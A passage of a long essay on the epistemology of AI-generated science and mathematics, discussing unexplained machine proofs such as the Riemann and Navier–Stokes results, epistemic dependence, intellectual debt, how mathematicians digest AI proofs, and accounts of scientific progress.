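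Experts are in the same position within their own fields. Hardwig described a 1983 paper on particles containing a charm quark, which had 99 authors. Around 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five regional groups then searched more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charm. Many of the authors would not have known how the others had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

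Hardwig saw two ways to describe such cases. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no single member does. He thought philosophers might find the second easier to accept, because it keeps the idea that whoever knows something must understand it. Bird and Hills argued in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (2024) that the division of labour in science makes it inevitable that experts often assert things they know only second-hand.

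Scientists use lithium without an explanation and a colleague's number without checking it, so they need a reason to treat a well-tested machine result differently. But any surgeon could repeat the test of ether and see the result, even though nobody understood how it worked. Few of the 99 physicists could check a colleague's analysis, but the colleague understood it. A machine result could lack both advantages if it were hard to test and nobody understood it.

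### Nobody to question

Hardwig's argument requires that a chain of people relying on one another end with someone who has the evidence. Heidari and Mohseni think AI can leave the chain without such a person. They consider the objection that science loses understanding all the time, and reply that when people stopped doing a task themselves, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers, whom others could question. They argue that AI can take over a task without anyone keeping that understanding.

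Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, draws on a moral distinction that many philosophers make between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. A physicist who invents data betrays colleagues in a way that a broken thermometer cannot. Koskinen says the usual rule is that scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves their trust. In her view, nobody can meet this condition for an AI system whose calculations no human can follow.

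Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies to Koskinen with the example of AlphaFold 2. Scientists need evidence that the program is reliable for the purpose at hand, and they need to be able to trust the people who tested it. They don't need to trust the program itself or find someone who understands how it works. On this view, Hardwig's chain still ends with people. The CASP assessors have the evidence that AlphaFold's predictions are accurate, and anyone can question them about it.

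Human experts are also less transparent than the contrast with machines suggests. Crooked Timber points out that people's minds are often opaque to one another and sometimes to themselves. An experienced radiologist may spot a tumour without being able to say how they recognised it, and any explanation they give afterwards may be wrong. Hospitals rely on such experts because of their training and track record.

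Ortmann's reply works for judging whether a result is correct, but less well for deciding whether to use it in a new situation. A physicist who supplies a number can usually say which assumptions it depends on and when it would stop being right. The CASP assessors can say how often AlphaFold succeeded on the proteins they tested, but for an altered protein they would have to run another test. Duede takes an intermediate position in a separate paper on AI and reliability, accepting that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning but arguing that their grounds for doing so are philosophically new.

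In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that experts, unlike laypeople, should aim to judge the evidence in their field for themselves rather than defer to others. If all the cardiologists in a city took their opinions from one AI system, a patient who consulted three of them would still have only one independent opinion.

Unlike a colleague's work, machine results come without an expert who can answer questions about them. The same was true of ether in 1846. Nobody could have explained how it worked, but surgeons knew exactly what they had done to the patient and what had happened next.

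### Proofs without a human strategy

Mathematicians argued for years about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, but people had devised its strategy. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept the proof partly for this reason, and partly because they could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that any human understands.

Gamburd ranks proofs on a staircase according to how much of each a human mind has followed. He wrote in September 2026, before the Riemann proof. His steps, from bottom to top, are roughly these:

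| Proof | What the machine did | What people have followed |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that a reader can see as a whole | Nothing | All of it |
| Four-colour theorem (1976) | Checked nearly 2,000 configurations | The strategy and the reduction to those cases |
| Kepler conjecture, formal proof (2014) | Checked the complete proof | The strategy |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster on singularities in fluids (August 2026) | Helped with the work | The main ideas |
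| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof (September 2026) | Assembled the strategy and wrote the proof | Earlier human work that it built on |
| A proof too intricate to follow in a lifetime | Everything | Nothing |

Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his work with Levent Alpöge to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Nobody was known to have read OpenAI's proof in full, but presumably someone could. Gamburd thinks the important distinction is between an unread proof like this one and an unreadable proof. He compares an unread proof to a promissory note, because anyone with the right training could still read it, and an unreadable one to an article of faith. He thinks mathematics will change fundamentally when mathematicians accept an unreadable proof and build on it, regardless of when a machine first produces one.

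The comparison with faith goes too far, because anyone with a suitable computer can run a Lean proof through a second, independent checker, and medieval believers had no such check on a revelation. Mathematicians therefore have better evidence that the Riemann proof is correct than their predecessors had for the four-colour theorem in 1976, although they understand less of the argument.

A proof can also move down the staircase. The Riemann proof now belongs above the Navier–Stokes proof because it came without any readable text. But Luke Sernau's version is already less than a hundredth as long as the original, and Landymore quotes Alpöge as betting that most of the original would turn out to be unnecessary. It is too early to say whether people can't understand the remaining argument or just haven't read it yet.

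Even a short proof can be impossible to follow. Gamburd mentions a computer proof by William McCune that a single equation is enough to define a group, one of the basic structures of algebra. It has only 30 lines, but no reader can follow even two consecutive ones. McCune worked on such problems in the 1990s, so proofs without a strategy people can follow are older than current AI, but they were too few and too specialized to worry most mathematicians.

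The recent proofs still depend heavily on human ideas. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing singular solutions by hand for simpler fluid equations, and OpenAI's agents started from work of this kind. The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a harder test, in which a prover would get no human mathematics except a conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan, as he originally stated it, and would have to decide whether it is true. Sarnak expects the prover to fail. As long as machines build on human theories, mathematicians will recognize many of the ideas in their proofs and have a starting point for understanding them.

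This may not last. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter expects that nothing in particular will require AI systems to keep to human concepts, just as nothing requires chess programs to explain their moves.

### Machines that also do the checking

Scientists have handed over parts of their work to tools for centuries. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics, lists telescopes, statistics and computers, and notes that geneticists don't read individual base pairs, just as astronomers don't grind their own lenses. People still had to interpret the results from these tools, but AI systems can also propose the hypothesis, interpret the data and review the paper. Heidari and Mohseni think this breaks with the past because people would normally discover a machine's mistakes through checking and criticism. Jeannot calls the change a difference "of kind" and worries that systematic errors will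 build up if the whole cycle runs without people.

How much this matters depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose an author and a reviewer each miss one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, one in a hundred gets past both of them. But if the reviewer misses exactly the errors that the author missed, one in ten still gets through. Two copies of one AI model could easily miss nearly the same errors. So could two scientists who learned the same wrong theory from the same textbook, though they have probably had different teachers and read different things.

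Lean's kernel can check a proof written by a language model without sharing the model's weaknesses, and its check is stricter than most human ones. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians usually need months to check an important proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think a proof should give people understanding, but they concede that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

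Some of those gaps are large. In the early 1980s mathematicians announced that they had classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 authors had written the argument, which ran to roughly 10,000 pages, and others soon began to build on it. One part turned out to be unfinished, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. A proof assistant would not have accepted the original, incomplete argument.

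Most sciences have no equivalent of the kernel. If one AI system analyses a clinical trial and another version of it reviews the analysis, both may rely on the same faulty assumption about patients who dropped out. Heidari and Mohseni want a check that does not depend entirely on the systems being checked. They think humans who understand the work will have to provide it until someone can independently confirm that the systems are reliable. A laboratory experiment can provide part of this check, since opinion does not affect whether a reaction fails, but someone still has to choose an experiment that could expose the error.

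### Intellectual debt

One unexplained drug is manageable because doctors can watch for side effects and researchers can spend decades studying how it works. Thousands of unexplained results that depend on one another would be much harder to manage. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what a society takes on when it uses answers before anyone can explain them. The society benefits early and can find the explanation later, but until then the answer may fail in ways that nobody can predict.

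Zittrain illustrates how such systems can interact with an example that doesn't involve AI. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that two sellers on Amazon were offering a used book about fly genetics for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. One seller was setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other was charging 1.27059 times the first seller's price, perhaps because it had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each round of updates therefore multiplied the price by

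0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million after 41 rounds. Each rule made sense on its own, and neither seller could have found the problem by testing only its own software. Eisen worked out both rules from a few days of prices. If the sellers had used opaque models, he would have seen the prices climb but might never have found out why.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Twenty drugs form 190 possible pairs, and 1,000 drugs form 499,500. If larger combinations matter too, 20 drugs allow more than a million. Nobody can test them all, so doctors use what they know about how drugs work to decide which combinations to worry about, but they can't do this for a drug whose mechanism is unknown.

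Results can also depend on one another in a chain. Zakharova (2024) observes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that researchers take most AlphaFold predictions at face value when they build further models, for example in drug discovery, and that experiments come much later. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten predictions, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are right. When the final experiment fails, researchers may not know which prediction was wrong.

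Formal proofs don't have this problem because the kernel checks the whole chain, so a theorem that rests on a thousand others is no more doubtful than one that rests on a few. A large volume of machine results in mathematics mainly threatens people's understanding, but in biology it can also make the conclusions less reliable.

Unexplained methods interacted with other changes long before computers. From the 1790s the Royal Navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice, without knowing about vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to lime juice, which contains much less of the vitamin. Steamships had shortened most voyages, so sailors usually got fresh food before they could fall ill, and nobody noticed that the new juice barely worked. In 1875 a British expedition left for the Arctic with lime juice, and many of its men developed scurvy.

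AI could create many more cases like this, but scientists can keep track of them. Zittrain proposes a kind of balance sheet that records where people have come to depend on unexplained answers. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that a paper reporting a result found by AI should state whether any human can explain it, and that a paper relying on such a result should say so. Researchers would then try to explain the riskiest results first, such as those that many other findings depend on or whose failure would be hard to reverse.

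These rules would not help with results that nobody looks at. Carter's main worry is that useful discoveries will be lost among more output than any human institution can sort through. He suggests building AI systems that explain findings instead of making new ones.

### Whether people will keep looking

Every explanation of an older method came from people who kept looking for one even though the method already worked. Bayer had been selling aspirin for about seventy years when John Vane worked out how it acts. Wilson studied renormalization after physicists had used it successfully for more than twenty years. If people stopped looking, a result could stay unexplained.

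In *After science*, a 2025 article in *Science*, Evans and Duede argue that human control over nature is beginning to outpace human understanding of it. In the past, they say, curiosity led people to seek understanding, which often gave them more control. With AI, whole areas of science may produce control without the same degree of understanding. They worry that this could weaken the curiosity that leads scientists to new questions.

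Medicine doesn't fit their history very well, because doctors could control pain, fever and mania long before they understood how the treatments worked. Their point about whole areas of science is stronger. Even when nobody could explain ether, physiologists understood a great deal about breathing and circulation, and they used that knowledge to investigate it. A field in which most results came from opaque systems would give researchers much less background knowledge to work with.

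Institutions could also stop looking for explanations even while individuals were still curious. Jeannot imagines an AI system that does in hours what a doctoral student does in three years. A university might sensibly hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Its output would rise at first, but after some years fewer people would understand the systems well enough to correct them. Zittrain points out that companies may be satisfied with answers that lack a theory, and that academics who would look for one may not have access to the models or the data.

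So far, mathematicians have not lost interest in explanations. De Toffoli and Duede report that many of them are deeply unhappy with the AI results. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard's complaint about the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao wants the profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it well, which would reward those who keep looking for explanations.

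AI may also produce explanations much faster than people have. Neuroscientists have studied anaesthesia for 180 years and still can't fully explain it, partly because experiments on the brain are slow. A proof is easier to work on because all of it is already in a computer. An AI system can shorten it, try removing assumptions and write out the main idea in many ways. Heidari and Mohseni accept that AI can help people gain genuine understanding.

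Jeannot worries that scientists might need AI to explain theories as well as to find them. But a mathematician who learns a proof from an AI-written explanation, as students learn from textbooks, has understood it if they can afterwards say, without the AI, how changing an assumption would affect the result.

### Differences of kind and of degree

Machine results differ in kind from older unexplained methods most clearly in mathematics. Apart from a few specialized computer proofs such as McCune's, a proof used to exist only because somebody had thought of its strategy. Mathematicians can now have a correct, thoroughly checked proof of a major theorem without anyone ever having understood its main idea, so no colleague can explain it to them.

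In the experimental sciences, machine results so far differ from the older unexplained methods mostly in degree. Doctors have always used drugs that nobody could explain, and simulations had become too long for anyone to follow years before the current AI systems. The larger number of unexplained results still matters, because a hospital that can investigate the interactions among 20 drugs cannot do the same for 1,000, even though each new drug is at least as well understood as lithium.

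AI's ability to carry out a whole research project, including the review, is also new in kind, but its effects depend on choices that scientists have not yet made. A journal can let one AI system write a paper and a similar one review it, or it can require an independent test and a human reviewer who has to defend the decision. Universities can keep training people to do the work themselves, and funders can pay for explanations of results that already work. The labels that Heidari and Mohseni propose are among the least demanding of these measures, but they are much easier to introduce early. An author can state in one sentence that a paper relies on a result nobody understands, whereas working this out years later for thousands of papers that cite one another would require a separate research project.

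## How people recover an explanation from a machine result

After a result has been labelled unexplained, somebody still has to read it, find the ideas in it and put them into a form that others can learn and use. Mathematicians call this work digestion. In 2026 they tried it on three AI results of very different difficulty: a counterexample that is quick to check, a proof that experts could read, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

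### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao describes what digestion involves in a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, published as *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and asks what would go wrong if mathematicians pursued only that. Each answer leads him to add a stage.

| Stage | What goes wrong without it | Backlog Tao expects before it |
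|---|---|---|
| Generating a proof | The problem stays open | None |
| Verifying it | Wrong proofs pile up, like the many that strangers email to mathematicians | Proofs that nobody has checked |
| Explaining it clearly | The proof is correct but nobody can explain it | Checked proofs with no readable account |
| Acceptance by other mathematicians, who use it in their own work | A readable paper has no effect on the field | Readable papers waiting for volunteer referees |
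| Absorption into standard theory | Students learn the first proof instead of the best one | Published results that nobody has worked into textbooks |

Mathematicians could treat solving a problem as their goal because other benefits tended to come with the solution. Someone who spent ten years on a hard problem usually learned why the answer was true, invented techniques and trained students. AI can deliver the solution without these benefits. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September twenty-five Fields medallists warned in an open letter against treating problem-solving as an end in itself.

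When Tao wrote in August, an online database of Erdős's problems already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of them, no expert had volunteered to check the argument, and some submitters said they were not qualified to check it themselves. Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and three months later they had one.

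Tao thinks the last two stages will be the hardest to speed up. Authors can write well, but they cannot make other people adopt their ideas. Absorption is even slower, because mathematicians have to agree on how general the theorem should be, which proof is the right one and how it relates to nearby results. He considers absorption the most valuable stage, and notes that AI models learned from the theories it produced. But some of it may be easier to automate than he expects. Luke Sernau's team and Claude rewrote the Riemann proof in a far shorter form in five days, which is part of what absorption requires.

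### Proofs that are too smooth

AI-written proofs have nearly perfect grammar, but Tao finds that they often dwell on trivial points and hurry through the new ideas, or even obscure them. He expects this to improve. He also worries that a proof can be so polished that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

Human authors leave traces of their difficulties, such as an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation or an apologetic remark, which show the reader where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out.

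Tao was an exceptionally able reader, and others may have given up on Bourgain. But Tao's point holds even if bad writing doesn't help people, because the rough passages were useful for showing what an expert had found hard. An editor could ask an AI model to mark the difficult steps in its proof, but the steps that took the model the most effort may not be the ones that people find difficult.

### The Jacobian conjecture

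The easiest of the three cases concerns maps made from polynomials. One such map takes a point (x, y) to a new point (u, v):

u = x + y², v = y

Anyone can undo it, because y = v and x = u − v². Calculus offers a test of whether a map can be undone near a given point. Write down how fast u and v change with x and y, and combine the four rates into a number called the Jacobian determinant:

(1 × 1) − (2y × 0) = 1

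A determinant of zero at a point would mean that the map flattens a tiny region around that point. Here the determinant is 1 everywhere, so the map never does this. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be undone by another polynomial map. The claim that it can is now called the Jacobian conjecture.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a mathematician confirms that the map's Jacobian determinant is constant and finds two points that the map sends to the same place. The map can't be undone because there is no way to tell which of the two points to go back to. Tao noted in a post that month, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that the result is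 extremely quick to verify.

He also noted that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree up to five, have 168 coefficients in total, so even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ maps to try. A formula that works despite such odds probably has some structure behind it, which a reader who only multiplies out the determinant won't see. Checking the result took very little work, so Tao could go straight to explaining it.

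### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number.

Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof, with their own comments, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The argument takes only about four pages, and its main idea can be explained starting from Erdős's grid.

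On a grid with spacing 1/5, a step of exactly one unit can go along an axis or 3/5 across and 4/5 up, because 3² + 4² = 5². There are 12 such steps in all. With spacing 1/65 there are 36, so every point far enough from the edge is exactly one unit from 36 others. But a finer grid also has more points, and the number of unit steps grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of points.

The model replaced the grid with points from number systems of higher and higher dimension. Each point has f coordinates, each of which is a position in a plane. The model used systems in which a step that has length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Keeping only one coordinate of every point gives an arrangement in the plane with the same unit distances.

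The advantage is that the points and the pairs both multiply as f grows. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that there are 100^f points and 200^f pairs. Then

pairs = 200^f ≈ (100^f)^1.15 = points^1.15

The exponent stays at 1.15 however large f becomes. Erdős's grid has f = 1, so it cannot benefit from this. In most families of number systems, however, the points become too sparse as the dimension rises. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s gives families in which this does not happen.

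Besides shortening the text, the mathematicians found a way to simplify the argument. After reading the proof, Will Sawin noticed that one prime number was enough where the model had used many, and Alon and colleagues call the original argument unnecessarily subtle in retrospect. They traced its ingredients to earlier work and identified the growing dimension as new. They also calculated ε for one explicit choice of number systems and got about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an exponent that close to 1, n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2.

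They had some of the text the model generated while working, which readers of AI proofs often lack. One passage suggested that the best arrangements might need extremely complicated algebraic numbers, and that this might be an opportunity instead of a nuisance. It concluded, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Alon had made a similar connection between such problems and number theory. The text was less helpful in explaining why the model used a construction based on the number 3 when one based on 2 is slightly simpler. The only clue was a passing reference to possible "nuisances".

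This disproof has gone further along Tao's path than most AI results. Experts have checked it, simplified it, generalized it and explained where its ideas come from. But they already knew the tools it used, and the argument was short enough for one person to read in full.

### Mapping the Riemann proof

Readers of the Riemann proof had neither advantage. The Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof within a day, but its code had almost no comments, so people began by making maps of it.

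The most informative source is an illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps.

1. The proof compares a weighted count of the primes up to y with a smooth estimate. The Riemann hypothesis amounts to saying that, apart from a small constant, the difference never exceeds about 0.046 times the square root of y. The proof establishes something weaker. It shows that certain combinations of such differences stay below a slightly higher ceiling, and only on some stretches of numbers. But each stretch is long, running from some number Y to Y^1.5, and there are stretches as far out as anyone likes.
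2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would cause waves that break through this ceiling. If the real part were 0.6, the waves would grow like y^0.6. Relative to the square root of y, they would become ten times as large whenever y increased by a factor of ten billion. The proof can put the ceiling close enough to the square root to rule out any such zero.
3. Zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of ½, so a zero at 0.4 would require another at 0.6. Since there are none to the right of ½, there are none to the left.

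The hard part is proving the ceiling. Number theorists understand the second and third steps well, and Lean has confirmed separately that those steps follow if the ceiling holds.

Alpöge has compared that part to Sergei Stepanov's 1969 new proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems, which limits how many solutions an equation can have. Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 3)¹⁰ does at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions. With ordinary whole numbers, there is no obvious way to make something equal zero "ten times over". Alpöge's proof imitates this repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift corresponds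 to one repeat. He credits Claude with suggesting that the chain should have about √X links for primes up to X.

This gives a mathematician some idea of the plan, but doesn't explain why the imitation works. The atlas lists the tools behind the ceiling, including theta lifts and several large theories from modern number theory, and links them to the relevant lines of code. A reader can't learn from this list which tools are essential, or whether the method would work on another problem.

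Rubinstein has tried to write this part out as ordinary mathematics, with the help of three AI systems. His guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates, and reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses. It proves none of these outright, though it works through the simplest case in full. Readers therefore know which thirteen statements to study, but have to go to the Lean code to see why they are true.

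Other maps cover more of the proof in less depth. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* draws every file as a rectangle coloured by field of mathematics, but the program's choices of field match a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares five formal proofs, including those of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The Riemann proof covers the most fields, effectively 12 out of 35, and 29% of its links join different fields. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software sorted the files, largely by their names. If the result is roughly right, few people could digest the proof alone, because each expert would be a beginner in most of its fields.

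The maps also suggest that much of the length will not matter to readers. Volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, as Jay reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026). The rest builds tools for that argument. Many of these are established theories not yet in Lean's library, so a specialist may already know them or can look them up. Deleting unused code removed at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's team shortened the proof far more by rewriting it, and besides the compact edition they released a readable one of about 300,000 lines with explanatory notes.

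Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. The real figure of 60,000 gives about 310 pages, which is probably too low because lines written to be compact tend to contain more mathematics.

Landymore reported that Alpöge had still not released a paper by the end of November. In *The Riemann Handbook*, a programmer known as tamnd was turning a Lean version of the proof into a book. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Torres notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Mathematicians have accepted that the theorem is true, but they have not accepted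 it in Tao's sense, which means using its ideas in their own work.

### How AI proofs differ from Euclid's

Part of the trouble may be that AI models write proofs differently from people. Li and colleagues tested this on the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. They asked three AI models to prove the propositions in order without looking at Euclid's proofs, using only his definitions, his basic assumptions and the propositions already proved. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

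The researchers then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English edition. They measured similarity by dividing the number of sources two proofs share by the number of different sources cited across the two. If one proof cites propositions 4 and 5 and another cites 4, 5 and 8, the similarity is 2/3, or about 0.67. The average similarity was 0.68 between two runs of Opus, but only 0.37 between Opus and Euclid. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

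Some of the difference arises because the models had to list everything they used, whereas Euclid relied on many definitions without citing them. The figure of 0.68 compares a model with itself, but different models also resembled one another more than they resembled Euclid. The models were presumably trained on Euclid, so this was hardly new mathematics. Fable took a genuinely different route from Euclid in 34 proofs, and Astra did so in 161.

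The finding still suggests one reason that long AI proofs are tiring to read. Readers can see the key idea at once when a proof cites Pythagoras's theorem. If the proof instead rebuilds the theorem from definitions, it is just as correct, but readers have to recognize the familiar result among the details. Opus's proofs averaged 568 words and Heath's 314. The style was also most common where readers most need help. Across the three Opus runs, the share of proofs that took a different route rose from 10% for propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest.

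### Learning from chess and Go programs

The best evidence that people can learn new ideas from a machine's work, and not just recognize old ones, comes from games, where researchers can measure whether players improve.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for patterns of activity that might correspond to chess concepts. They kept the patterns that they could teach to a weaker version of the program and that seemed missing from human play. Then they tested whether four grandmasters could learn the concepts. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

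All four players chose AlphaZero's move more often in the final round, with gains of between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each round had only about a dozen puzzles, so the smallest gain was one more correct answer. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to such odd positions. A player can also develop a feel for a type of position without being able to say what the idea is.

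Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) did a much larger study of Go, analysing 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chances of winning after that move with the chances after the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

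The timing makes it likely that programs caused the improvement, but it doesn't show how much the players understood. Some players memorized the openings the programs played most, and in a separate study, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, where memory helps most. Even when a move is new to the records, the player may have prepared it at home with a program. Because the researchers graded the moves with a program of the same kind, imitating the programs would raise a player's score.

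Go players can test whether they understand an idea by playing it against a program a hundred times, and they will lose if they are wrong. A mathematician who reads an explanation of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis gets no such feedback.

### Illusions of understanding

People can therefore believe they have recovered an explanation when they have not. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three ways this can happen:

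- In the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists think they understand something more deeply than they do. A reader might feel this after a fluent AI summary of the Riemann proof that never says why the ceiling holds.
- In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they think they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those that AI tools can test. Biologists might neglect how proteins fold because AlphaFold predicts only the finished shape.
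- In the illusion of objectivity, they treat a tool as having no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists now trust AI the way people trust experts, and could end up producing more while understanding less. They trace this risk to the useful habit of relying on what other people understand, which makes it easy to mistake access to an expert for expertise. Better models would not solve the problem, because scientists would trust a more convincing model more.

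Their article reports no measurements, but experiments support parts of its argument. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. In a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some with GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chat version scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

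In both experiments, people discovered the gap only when they had to do something without help. Henk de Regt and others argue that understanding is an ability, and their view suggests three such tests for a mathematical result.

A person who understands a proof should be able to predict what happens when the problem changes. For the unit distance problem, an examiner could ask whether the construction still works if distance is measured differently, so that another curve replaces the circle. The construction depends on the product of two complex numbers of size 1 also having size 1. A typical curve has no such rule, so someone who has understood the proof will expect the construction to fail. Alon and colleagues mention earlier work showing that unit distances behave quite differently for such curves.

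They should also be able to find the step that fails in cases where the theorem's conclusion is false. For the Riemann proof, number theorists already have a good example in a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied in 1936. It has the same kind of mirror symmetry as the zeta function, but some of its zeros lie off the central line. Unlike the zeta function, it cannot be written as a product with one factor for each prime. The mirror step of the proof would apply to it, so the argument must fail earlier. Anyone who can explain exactly where and why has learned something that the kernel's check does not show.

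Finally, they should be able to prove the result again without the machine, preferably some weeks later and with different choices. They could pick another set of primes for the unit distance problem, or try to build an essentially different counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Lean could check many of the answers, so examiners would not have to rely on how confident the candidate sounds.

### Results with no short explanation

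These tests all assume that there is an explanation a person can learn, but logicians have proved that there isn't always one. Suppose that every provable statement had a proof no longer than some limit that a computer could calculate from the statement's length. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement. So some short statements have only proofs that are far too long for anyone to read.

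In 2016, Marijn Heule and colleagues used a computer to study whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. People understand the search method, but the proof doesn't explain why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825, and there may be no explanation to find.

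People might also be unable to recover an explanation because it uses unfamiliar concepts. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might be able to find such a distinction inside a model and alter it to change the model's behaviour, without being able to say what it means. Their formal argument is that a model's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. But the same is true of whole numbers, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether models use any indescribable properties.

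This worry applies less to formal proofs than to predictions. Everything in a Lean proof, including any new definition, is ultimately built from concepts that people wrote down. A mathematician may not see why a model used a particular definition, but can always find out what it means.

Zador suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. By that standard, it matters how far a proof can be shortened. By 1997 mathematicians had reduced the nearly 2,000 configurations in the proof of the four-colour theorem to 633, but that was still too many to check without a computer. The Riemann proof, by contrast, shrank quickly, and nobody yet knows how much shorter it can get.

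## Whether an unexplained result counts as scientific progress

Mathematicians may need years to explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they may never explain all of it. Whether number theory has advanced in the meantime depends on what scientific progress is. Philosophers have proposed four main accounts of it, and an unexplained result fits some much better than others.

### Four accounts of progress

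Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* uses theories of the atom to introduce the problem. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson then found that they contain electrons, Ernest Rutherford found that they have a nucleus, and Niels Bohr explained why they give off light only at certain wavelengths. Each theory improved on the one before, but all of them were strictly speaking false, so progress can't simply mean discovering the truth.

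In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) argues that science progresses precisely when knowledge accumulates. A person knows something only if it is true and they believe it and have good evidence for it. Dalton's theory was false, so nobody could know it. But Bird argues that false theories can imply weaker, true statements, such as that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, and that scientists made progress by coming to know those.

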